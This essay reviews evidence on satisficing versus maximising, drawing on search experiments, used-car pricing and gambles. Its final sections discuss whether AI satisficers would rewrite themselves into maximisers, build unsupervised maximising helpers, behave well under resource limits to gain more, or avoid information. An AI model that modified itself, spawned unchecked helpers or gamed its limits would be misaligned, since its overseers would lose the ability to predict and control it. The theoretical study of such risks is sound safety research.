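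A single fixed level doesn't produce this pattern, because all the options above it tie. The pattern does appear if the level depends on what is available. Suppose someone accepts any flat within 8 points of the best on offer. They will take either of two flats scoring 85 and 90, and either of two scoring 90 and 95, but given 85 and 95 they will take only the 95. Choices like these would be evidence against a fixed level, but they wouldn't establish that the person was satisficing, because a maximiser who couldn't detect small differences between flats would make them too.

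### Observations that would tell them apart

A record of the search is more useful than a record of the final choice. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for an observer who can see which options a person looked at and in what order. The chosen option should be the last one the person looked at, unless they looked at all of them. The person should also be less likely to continue searching when the best option so far is better. These predictions distinguish a satisficer from someone who searches for a fixed time and then picks the best option, but not from an optimal searcher with a constant reservation value, who also stops at the first option above a fixed level.

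We have to change the problem to tell an optimal searcher from a search satisficer. The table gives predictions for three people who would all accept an $82 offer for the bicycle. The optimal searcher has a reservation value of $80, the search satisficer has a fixed level of $80, and the capped maximiser has no use for more than $80.

| Change | Optimal searcher | Search satisficer | Capped maximiser |
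|---|---|---|---|
| Each offer costs more | Accepts less | Still holds out for $80 | Accepts less |
| Offers become free | Collects them all | Stops at the first of at least $80 | Has no reason to continue past $80 |
| All offers arrive at once | Takes the highest | Takes the highest, like Simon's seller | Takes any of at least $80 |
| $82 for certain, or an even chance of $70 or $100 | Gambles, if each dollar is worth the same | Takes the $82 | Takes the $82 |

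No single row identifies all three. When offers become free, the satisficer and the capped maximiser both stop early, and only showing them all the offers at once reveals which still wants more money. The gamble needs particular care because an optimal searcher who dislikes risk might also take the $82. A satisficer whose aspiration level moves is harder to recognise because it eventually responds to higher costs, but its delay in responding distinguishes it.

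### Watching people search

Psychologists have developed 12 questionnaires that ask people whether they satisfice, but the answers don't show whether people would change their stopping point if the cost of searching changed. Fasolo and Misuraca (2018), in *A decision-maker's dilemma*, a summary of their review of this research, also found that the choice of questionnaire predicts whether maximisers or satisficers come out happier and better at making decisions. Studies using the first questionnaire, from 2002, found that satisficers had less regret and higher self-esteem, but later questionnaires have led researchers to revise that answer several times.

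Caplin, Dean and Martin observed the search itself. They had New York University students choose among amounts of money written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", which paid $8 if chosen. Each set had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations. The students knew how the amounts were distributed, so the task involved risk in Artinger and colleagues' sense.

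In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option about 7% of the time when choosing among 10 simple sums, and about 65% of the time when choosing among 40 complicated ones, with an average loss of $7.12.

The second experiment, with 76 students, was designed to reveal how they searched. They could select any option at any time and change it as often as they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes, without telling them in advance, and paid them for the option they had selected at that moment. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected.

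Almost 70% of the students moved to a higher amount in more than nine out of ten switches, which suggests that they worked out one sum at a time and kept the best. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the level at which students stopped searching. For the 68 students who clearly searched in this way, the estimates were:

| Options in the set | Sums with three operations | Sums with seven operations |
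|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The rule that students keep searching below these levels and stop above them correctly described about 86% of their decisions to stop or continue with simple sums, and about 78% with complicated ones. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The rule fit a few students very poorly, partly because the estimates assume that everyone facing the same kind of set had the same level.

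Two other explanations fit the data less well. One was that students searched for a fixed time, but those who found a large amount early stopped quickly. The other was that students looked at every option but made arithmetic mistakes. To fit their choices from sets of 40 simple sums, the typical error would have had to be about $3.50, when the average option was worth only $4. Even with errors that large, students would have missed the best option in about 25% of those sets, but they missed it in about 38%. They would also have switched to a worse option more often than they did.

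Most of the students had something like an aspiration level, but an optimal searcher would have one too. The evidence on whether the students' levels were optimal is mixed. They accepted less when the sums were harder, as an optimal searcher would if harder sums raised the search cost. But they held out for more in larger sets, even though the optimal level doesn't depend on the size of the set.

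We can express this discrepancy as a difference in search costs. The amounts followed an exponential distribution with an average of about $4, so small amounts were common and large ones increasingly rare. If the best amount so far is r, looking at one more option adds about 4 × e^(−r/4) dollars on average. A level of $9.54 is therefore optimal if a look costs about 37 cents, and a level of $15.54 if it costs about 8 cents. But the students were adding up the same kind of sum in both cases, so an optimal searcher would need some reason to treat each sum as more than four times as costly with 10 on the screen as with 40.

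Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a habit from everyday life, where we often don't know how good the options tend to be and a large set may be worth exploring to find out. The students didn't need to do this, because they had been told the distribution.

As the two minutes passed, it became more likely that the computer had already recorded the choice that determined a student's payment. Further search was then less likely to raise that payment, so an optimal searcher would gradually lower the level at which they stopped. Caplin and colleagues tested whether a falling level explained the students' choices better than a fixed one. Of the comparisons that each hypothesis allowed, 32% were inconsistent with a falling level and 24% with a fixed one.

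This is fairly good evidence that the students weren't recalculating the best stopping point as they searched. But they did respond to incentives. With the same two-minute limit, they missed the best option in 39.5% of rounds when their final choice always counted, and in 43.6% when the choice they held at a random moment counted instead. They seem to have searched less when searching was worth less, without making the exact adjustment that the theory requires.

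The order of search affected what the students chose. About 53% of those in the second experiment searched the screen from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. An observer who saw only their final choices might have thought they preferred sums at the top of the screen, much as our flat hunter seemed to prefer Birch.

Eye-tracking evidence is similarly mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked where people looked while they chose from sets of different sizes. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, but their stopping rule had features of both optimal search and satisficing. They also looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices.

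Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could learn from experience came to approximate an optimal stopping rule. An aspiration level first set by guesswork can therefore end up near the optimal one. This makes it hard to identify satisficing by studying experienced people in a stable environment, and suggests that the best time to look for it is just after the environment has changed.

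### Selling used cars

Used-car dealers don't know the distribution of offers, and their market keeps changing. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed two BMW models on a large German website for 15 months. They traced the prices of 16,356 cars from 628 dealers and classified 97% of the dealers as using an aspiration level. The level here is the asking price, and the dealer searches for a buyer who will pay it.

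The 97% combines three groups. In the largest, 51% of dealers kept a price for a fixed time, 24 days on average, and then lowered it, repeating this until the car sold. Another 27% also lowered their prices in steps, but waited longer before the first cut than before later ones. The remaining 19% set one price and never changed it.

Including this last group seems generous, because a dealer who never changes a price might have an aspiration level but might also have calculated the best price once and kept to it. These 117 dealers started with lower prices than the others and accounted for only 3% of the cars. Without them, the share of dealers who visibly adjusted an aspiration level is still about 78%.

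Lowering a price in steps doesn't by itself distinguish satisficing from optimising, since Simon's optimal seller also accepts less as a deadline approaches. The timing of the changes is more informative, because the number of these cars on the market changed by more than 20% within three months, and a dealer who kept recalculating the best price would presumably respond when conditions changed, whether or not 24 days had passed. The cost of changing prices doesn't seem to explain why dealers don't change them more often. When Artinger and Gigerenzer interviewed 55 dealers about nine explanations for keeping prices constant, the dealers gave that cost a low rating. They gave much higher ratings to searching for the best price with an aspiration level and to choosing prices that end in attractive digits.

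In the interviews, 88% of dealers said they reconsidered prices at fixed intervals, but 70% said they consulted websites or market surveys before deciding how much to change a price. Most dealers thus seem to follow a simple timetable for reconsidering prices, but use a fair amount of information to set them.

Dealers waited roughly 3% less time before changing a price for each additional competitor in their region, and for each additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. Dealers in richer regions waited longer. These adjustments all go in a sensible direction, so they could be evidence of optimising, but the local market accounted for only about 3% of the variation in waiting times. Adding the characteristics of the dealers and their cars raised this to about 8%. If the dealers were optimising, their waiting times depended mostly on things that Artinger and Gigerenzer didn't measure.

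Artinger and Gigerenzer also report first evidence that these rules can earn more than the pricing strategy in the equilibrium model that fits the market as a whole. This suggests that a dealer who switched from the simple rule to the model's strategy could lose money. The rules may still earn less than the best possible strategy, since nobody knows what that is for a used-car dealer.

### Gambles around a target

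Observing when people stop searching doesn't show whether their utility changes at the level where they stop. Gambles are better suited to testing this. If utility jumps at an aspiration level, as in Diecidue and van de Ven's model, a lottery should suddenly become more attractive when one of its outcomes moves from just below that level to just above it.

Diecidue and colleagues used this idea in their two experiments on a possible jump at zero. They made some lotteries much harder to evaluate than others by varying the number of outcomes and using both round and awkward probabilities. They found no sign of a jump at zero in either the simple or the complex lotteries, although people might be expected to fall back on a simple question, such as how likely they are to win anything, when a lottery is complicated.

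Overall, the choices fitted prospect theory, though they would also be consistent with people having different aspiration levels. They are little evidence of whether people satisfice when they search, because a search satisficer's utility need not have a jump.

A better experiment would first find each person's own level by letting them search until they stopped, and then offer them gambles around that level. Suppose someone regularly stops at $80, and we offer them a choice between $75 for certain and an even chance of $60 or $82. The gamble is worth $71 on average, but it is the only way to reach $80. They should take the gamble if they stop at $80 because anything less counts as failure, and the $75 if they stop there because another look costs $2.

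## Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser

The students and car dealers could move their aspiration levels, but they couldn't replace their whole way of making decisions. An artificial agent might be able to, if it can rewrite its own program or write the program of its successor. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a threshold satisficer with this ability can very easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser.

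### Armstrong's argument

Suppose the agent's utility is U, and compare how much U it can expect if it becomes a maximiser with how much it can expect if it stays as it is. In general,

E[U if it becomes a maximiser] ≥ E[U if it stays a satisficer]

because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So if the satisficer has a strategy that clears its threshold, a maximiser in its place would clear it too. The satisficer doesn't even have to find the strategy first, because it can leave that to the maximiser. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way to succeed.

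In *On choosing how to choose* (2023), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proves a version of this inequality. He imagines someone who must pick a decision theory before knowing which decision they will face. Expected utility theory selects an option with the highest expected utility in every decision. Averaged over all the decisions that might come up, it therefore does at least as well as any rival, by the standard of expected utility.

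The proof assumes that the choice of theory doesn't affect which decision comes up. Armstrong makes a similar exception for cases where other agents penalise you for being a maximiser. The proof also assumes that the satisficer and the maximiser are alike in every other way. One commenter defined a satisficer as an agent that takes into account the resources its own calculations use, and such an agent might well expect to do worse as a maximiser.

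With these exceptions, the argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a threshold satisficer. On the paperclip menu with a threshold of 9, the new maximiser would choose L, whose expected utility of 1,000 is above the threshold. But the title of Armstrong's post makes a stronger claim, that satisficers *want* to change. An agent that stayed a satisficer and took S would also reach its threshold, and one commenter asked why it wouldn't be satisfied with that.

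Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the agent's requirement by itself, whereas staying a satisficer might not. If staying were always enough, he wrote, the agent would be content to remain a satisficer forever and never get anything done. This reply is hasty, because the agent can remain a satisficer and still act, using its existing way of choosing to choose S.

His later explanation in *Agents that don't become maximisers* supports a weaker conclusion, that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. If one policy has a higher expected utility than another, a maximiser must prefer it, but a satisficer need only find it at least as acceptable. A satisficer is therefore free to maximise, while a maximiser isn't free to settle for less. This is still enough to worry someone who chose a satisficer for its modest aims.

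### Sally on the game show

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer does need to change. Sally's utility is the number of paperclips she has, and her threshold is 9. She is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, she gets 8 paperclips. If it lands heads, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down.

Sally knows that if the coin lands heads she will take the 9 paperclips, because they are good enough. A maximiser would turn them down and get 10.

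| Before the toss, Sally | Tails | Heads | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9 = 8.5 |
| becomes a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 9 |

Of these two, only becoming a maximiser reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself.

The example assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable offer. Her rule would also allow her to refuse it, since 10 paperclips are acceptable too. Suppose she would refuse the 9 with probability r. She would then expect 9 + r paperclips after heads, and before the toss she would expect

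1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × (9 + r) = 8.5 + r/2

which reaches 9 only if r is 1. Any chance that she will settle for 9 makes staying as she is unacceptable.

Sally also needs to change only if her threshold falls in a narrow range, above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If it were 8.5 or less, she could stay as she is, and if it were above 9, no plan would reach it before the toss. Even within that range, she could make a much smaller change, such as asking the host to skip the first offer, and remain a satisficer about everything else.

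Another commenter objected that a satisficer would see the game as worth 9 from the start and be content. But the game is worth 9 only to someone who will refuse the first offer, and Sally can't count on refusing it.

### Why the coin toss matters

Sally's trouble comes from the violation of independence that we saw with S and L. It takes three steps to derive:

1. Sally's rule treats 9 paperclips for certain and 10 for certain as equally acceptable.
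2. Mix each with the same third option, an even chance of 8 paperclips. The expected numbers are now 8.5 and 9.
3. The first mixture falls short of her threshold and the second reaches it, so they aren't equally acceptable.

If "equally acceptable" means that Sally is indifferent between the certain amounts, independence requires her to be indifferent between the mixtures as well. But the difference between the amounts matters to her before the toss, when she is choosing between the mixtures, and stops mattering after heads, when she is choosing between the certain amounts. She rewrites herself because she can foresee this change.

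A plain maximiser never has this reason to rewrite itself. Its expected utility before the toss is half the utility of 8 paperclips plus half the utility of whatever it gets after heads, so a better result after heads always raises the total. The best choice after heads is therefore part of the best plan before the toss.

Sally could also avoid the conflict by choosing a complete strategy at the outset and sticking to it. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, another LessWrong post, describes this as one of two ways to apply decision theory to a series of choices. The other, which Sally uses, is to consider only the actions available at each moment. With a complete strategy, she would compare "take the 9" with "refuse the 9" and find that only the second reaches her threshold. She would later refuse the 9 because that was her plan, without needing to rewrite herself.

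Updateless decision theory is the best-known proposal of this kind. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer using such a theory would behave like a maximiser in many situations. A commenter pointed out that it would still be closer to the original satisficer than a pure maximiser is, because it would break ties in its usual way whenever several strategies were good enough. With a threshold of 8.5, for instance, both of Sally's strategies are acceptable, and she may take the 9. She has to act like a maximiser only when the best strategy is the only acceptable one.

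Armstrong added that an agent with limited foresight might still rewrite itself in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. Sally, for example, would expect only 8.9995 paperclips even if she were 99.9% sure that she would stick to her plan, and that isn't enough for her.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that use versions of updateless decision theory keep their properties over time. *Tiling Without Omniscience* extends their work to an agent that may be slightly wrong about what it will choose later. If that error loses the agent at most a small amount of utility in every case, the agent can't gain more than that amount by modifying itself. Both works study expected-utility maximisers, for which a small error gives only a small reason to change. The result is less reassuring for a threshold satisficer, because a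 tiny shortfall can make a plan unacceptable.

### The same game with other satisficers

The capped maximiser and the agent with step utility have no reason to rewrite themselves before the game. For the capped maximiser, 9 and 10 paperclips are both worth 9, so the game has an expected utility of 8.5 whether the agent stays as it is or becomes a plain maximiser. For the agent with step utility, 9 and 10 paperclips are both worth 1 and 8 are worth 0, so the expected utility is 1/2 either way.

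Both agents are indifferent only because the game offers no long shot. The paperclip menu does offer one, L, and a plain maximiser would take it. L is worth almost nothing to a capped maximiser, which would therefore lose almost everything it wanted by turning into a plain maximiser. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observed that an agent that maximises a capped quantity will not turn itself into a maximiser of the uncapped quantity if it expects to do worse by its own standards.

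So these agents sometimes have a strong reason to stay as they are. But when they are indifferent, nothing in their preferences stops them from becoming maximisers. A minor convenience could decide the matter, such as the maximiser's program being a line shorter.

A satisficer may also have a positive reason to build a maximiser without becoming one. A simple and effective way to get enough of something is often to build a "minion" that gathers as much as it can. A commenter who had written about the problem in 2009 thought the real difficulty was this kind of building, not self-modification.

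Suppose an agent with step utility is 99.9% sure that it will have 9 paperclips, and a helper that makes as many as possible would raise this to 99.99%. Building the helper is worth 0.0009 to the agent, just as another recount was. The agent wouldn't want the helper to gamble away the paperclips the agent already had. But it could lock those up and let the helper take any risks with everything else, since nothing else matters to the agent.

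Once the agent had its 9 paperclips, the helper might carry on unsupervised. The agent would gain nothing by stopping it, and might lose a little, because extra paperclips are useful spares. The same commenter suggested limiting the time and resources such machines could use. Another replied that an unfriendly machine might behave well under the limits to get more resources.

A search satisficer is harder to predict. Under Simon's main rule, every possible outcome has to be satisfactory. With an aspiration level of 9, Sally would reject both staying as she is and rewriting herself, because either way she gets only 8 paperclips on tails. She would have to lower her level to 8, and then both options would be acceptable. On the paperclip menu, she would reject becoming a plain maximiser, since her new self would take L and probably end up with nothing. Requiring every outcome to be satisfactory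 makes the rule hard to meet, but it gives some protection here.

But it gives none when the maximiser would take no risks. If the only options were S and T, which yield 9 and 12 paperclips for certain, becoming a maximiser would be as satisfactory as taking S. The agent's choice would then depend on which it considered first. One commenter thought that Armstrong's conclusion might still hold for a search satisficer if it considered easier actions first and rewriting itself was easy. A designer could put rewriting late in the order or leave it out, but this would help only while the agent kept finding something else that was good enough, because Simon's agent looks for new options when none of the ones it has are satisfactory.

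### Consistent but not stable

Yudkowsky calls a way of choosing reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it can approve of building another agent that uses it, and reflectively stable if the agent would build *only* agents that use it. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which will build only other paperclip maximisers because any other successor would make fewer paperclips. A threshold satisficer can approve of another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it can also approve of a maximiser that it expects to clear the threshold, so it isn't reflectively stable.

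Stability matters to designers because it makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict. It doesn't guarantee safety, since a paperclip maximiser that stays one may be very dangerous. Arbital's *Other-izing* says that if an agent can rewrite itself extensively, an analysis that assumes it is a satisficer may stop applying. Even an agent that can't do this might create parts that don't satisfice, inside itself or in its surroundings. The entry describes the same instability in a "meliorizer", which changes its policy only when it finds one with a higher expected utility. Such an agent may become a maximiser because doing so may have a higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer.

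Armstrong disagreed with Yudkowsky about consistency. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, he wrote that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. They mostly disagree about how much consistency requires. Sally can't approve of staying a satisficer when her threshold is 9, but she can when it is 8.5. Yudkowsky is right if a consistent satisficer only has to be able to approve of another satisficer in some situations, while Armstrong is right if it has to be able to do so in every situation.

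Pettigrew judges theories of rational choice by whether they are self-recommending, a test much like consistency. A theory is self-recommending if someone who used it to choose a decision theory would be permitted to choose that same theory. He argues that no theory that fails this test can be correct, because if a theory were right about which choices are permissible, it could hardly be impermissible to use it.

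By this standard, Sally's rule fails when her threshold is 9, because the rule doesn't permit her to keep using it. But it could pass if she just lowered her threshold. Pettigrew warns that passing may mean very little, because a theory that permits everything also permits itself. A satisficer with a low threshold is reflectively consistent for much the same reason.

An unstable satisficer need not become a maximiser, and might instead become worse at getting what it originally wanted. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that accept any action close enough to the best. These agents are a little like threshold satisficers whose threshold depends on the available actions. They also discount the future, so each step counts for less than the one before.

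Suppose the agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step, each step counts for 90% as much as the last, and the agent will accept any loss of up to 0.01. The most it can get from any point onwards, counted from that point, is 10 units. A loss 66 steps away counts for only about a thousandth as much as a loss now. The agent may therefore accept a modification that throws away all 10 units from then on, because from where it stands the loss is just under 0.01. In general, the worst loss after t steps is

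min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where ε is the loss the agent tolerates and γ is the discount factor, here 0.01 and 0.9. The loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose.

This doesn't happen to a perfect optimiser whose utility function is slightly wrong. If the error is also 0.01 per step, the optimiser loses at most 0.2 units, however long it runs, because it won't modify itself in ways that look worse by its own standards. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and they assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. Their result still undermines the idea that tolerating small losses is a harmless way to make an agent less extreme, because the tolerance applies to every decision, including decisions about what the agent will tolerate later.

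### Adding an upper limit

A threshold satisficer can become a maximiser because it accepts any expected utility above its threshold. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer tries to keep its expected utility between two limits, so it won't become a maximiser of U if maximising U would push its expected utility above the upper limit. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested a very similar agent, which is satisfied only when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11.

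If the agent faces no uncertainty, it behaves sensibly and picks a policy whose utility U lies between the limits. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of a different utility, which is 1 when U is between the limits and 0 otherwise. It starts to behave oddly when outcomes are uncertain.

In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its utility will be whichever one it picks. If its limits are just below and just above 1/2, it can pick at random. If they are just below and just above 2/3, it has to take the higher number almost every time, like a maximiser. For limits in between, it might take the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random, which averages 25/48, or about 0.52. (Armstrong gives 19/48, but the higher of two numbers that are both above 1/2 averages 5/6, not 1/3.) No natural utility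 function would lead an agent to choose this way.

*Agents that don’t become maximisers* contains a stranger example. An agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be more than 4 and less than 6. Its options are 0, 5 and 10 paperclips, but someone will remove one of them at random before it chooses. Suppose it decides in advance which it will take from each possible pair:

| Pair left | It takes |
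|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 |

It will get (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5 paperclips on average, which is its target. But it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, so its choices form a cycle. Taking the other option from every pair also averages 5 and forms a cycle. The six remaining plans that don't involve chance all rank the options consistently, but none of them averages 5. Always taking the larger number, for instance, averages 25/3, or about 8.3.

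This agent can wait to see which pair is left, then take 5 if it can and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the options were 0, 4 and 11, it might be left with 0 and 4, and then it couldn't get the expected number above 4. Armstrong says it would want to modify itself beforehand to deal with this. Like Sally, it can meet its standard by planning in advance, but may fail to if it waits to choose.

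The agent may also avoid information. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to be between 40% and 60% confident of some claim, and that could watch a video showing whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already in that range, it does best not to watch. An agent that could rewrite itself first would never need to avoid information, because it could make itself ignore whatever it learned.

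When asked whether such an agent might rewrite itself to trust a biased source, Armstrong answered that the design was "highly unstable" and would usually turn into something else very quickly. The upper limit therefore stops the agent from becoming a maximiser of U, but doesn't make it reflectively stable. Armstrong said the design wasn't directly useful, and offered it as a counterexample to the idea that every agent that can modify itself becomes a maximiser.

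### Later designs and a look at real models

Later researchers took Armstrong's 2011 argument as a reason to drop "at least" from the agent's goal. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on an internship supervised by Jobst Heitzig in 2023, quotes the argument and proposes agents that aim for an expected return equal to a target. The method showed promise in simple tasks where the agent repeatedly chose among a few sources of reward, but did less well in more complex ones. Early in training, some agents underestimated what they could get. They began each attempt by maximising, overshot the target, and later learned to avoid rewards towards the end of each attempt.

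An agent with an exact target can still reach it by choosing at random between extreme policies. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, which might choose at random between an ice age and runaway warming. The post calls this catastrophic, and its algorithm looks for actions between these extremes.

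Dima and colleagues found that a satisficer can also move away from maximising, the opposite of the change Armstrong feared. Their agent starts out as a threshold satisficer if the user asks for an expected total of at least some number, so maximising is acceptable at first. But the agent adjusts its range of acceptable totals after every step. Suppose the apple-buying robot takes the bus, which offers between 2 and 4 apples on average, and reaches the market in time. Its acceptable range is at most 2 apples wide, so it can't cover everything from 3 to 6 and may exclude 6. The agent may then have to avoid maximising where an ordinary satisficer wouldn't. It behaves this way because the designers chose how it updates its aspirations, which doesn't show that it would keep the same algorithm if it could replace it.

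None of these arguments depends on how existing AI models behave. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a forum post from February 2026, describes current models as satisficers that don't seem to reason about how to minimise uncertainty, and says that so far they aren't becoming maximisers to be surer of success. Its author thought open-ended goals were more likely to come from training on open-ended tasks, or from rewards that accumulate without a natural end.

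In one reply, a commenter attributed the models' stopping to limited ability, such as difficulty keeping track of a long task. The commenter thought a model with the same values and greater abilities might maximise, so today's models could be a poor guide. This is possible, but the commenter gave no evidence that greater ability would have this effect.

Another commenter argued that a mind is very unlikely to be indifferent between two options, because it will usually have some reason to prefer one. If so, a threshold satisficer's indifference among acceptable plans may be hard to achieve in practice. Some small preference would decide between them, and whether the agent became a maximiser would depend on that preference.

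Models do stop, which is fairly good evidence against the idea that any capable system will keep checking its work forever. This has much less bearing on Armstrong's argument, because a model that finishes a task and stops has usually had no easy way to replace itself with a maximiser. A closer test would copy Sally's game by giving the model an average to reach, a first offer that was good enough once it arrived, and the option of handing the decision to a maximiser before the coin toss.
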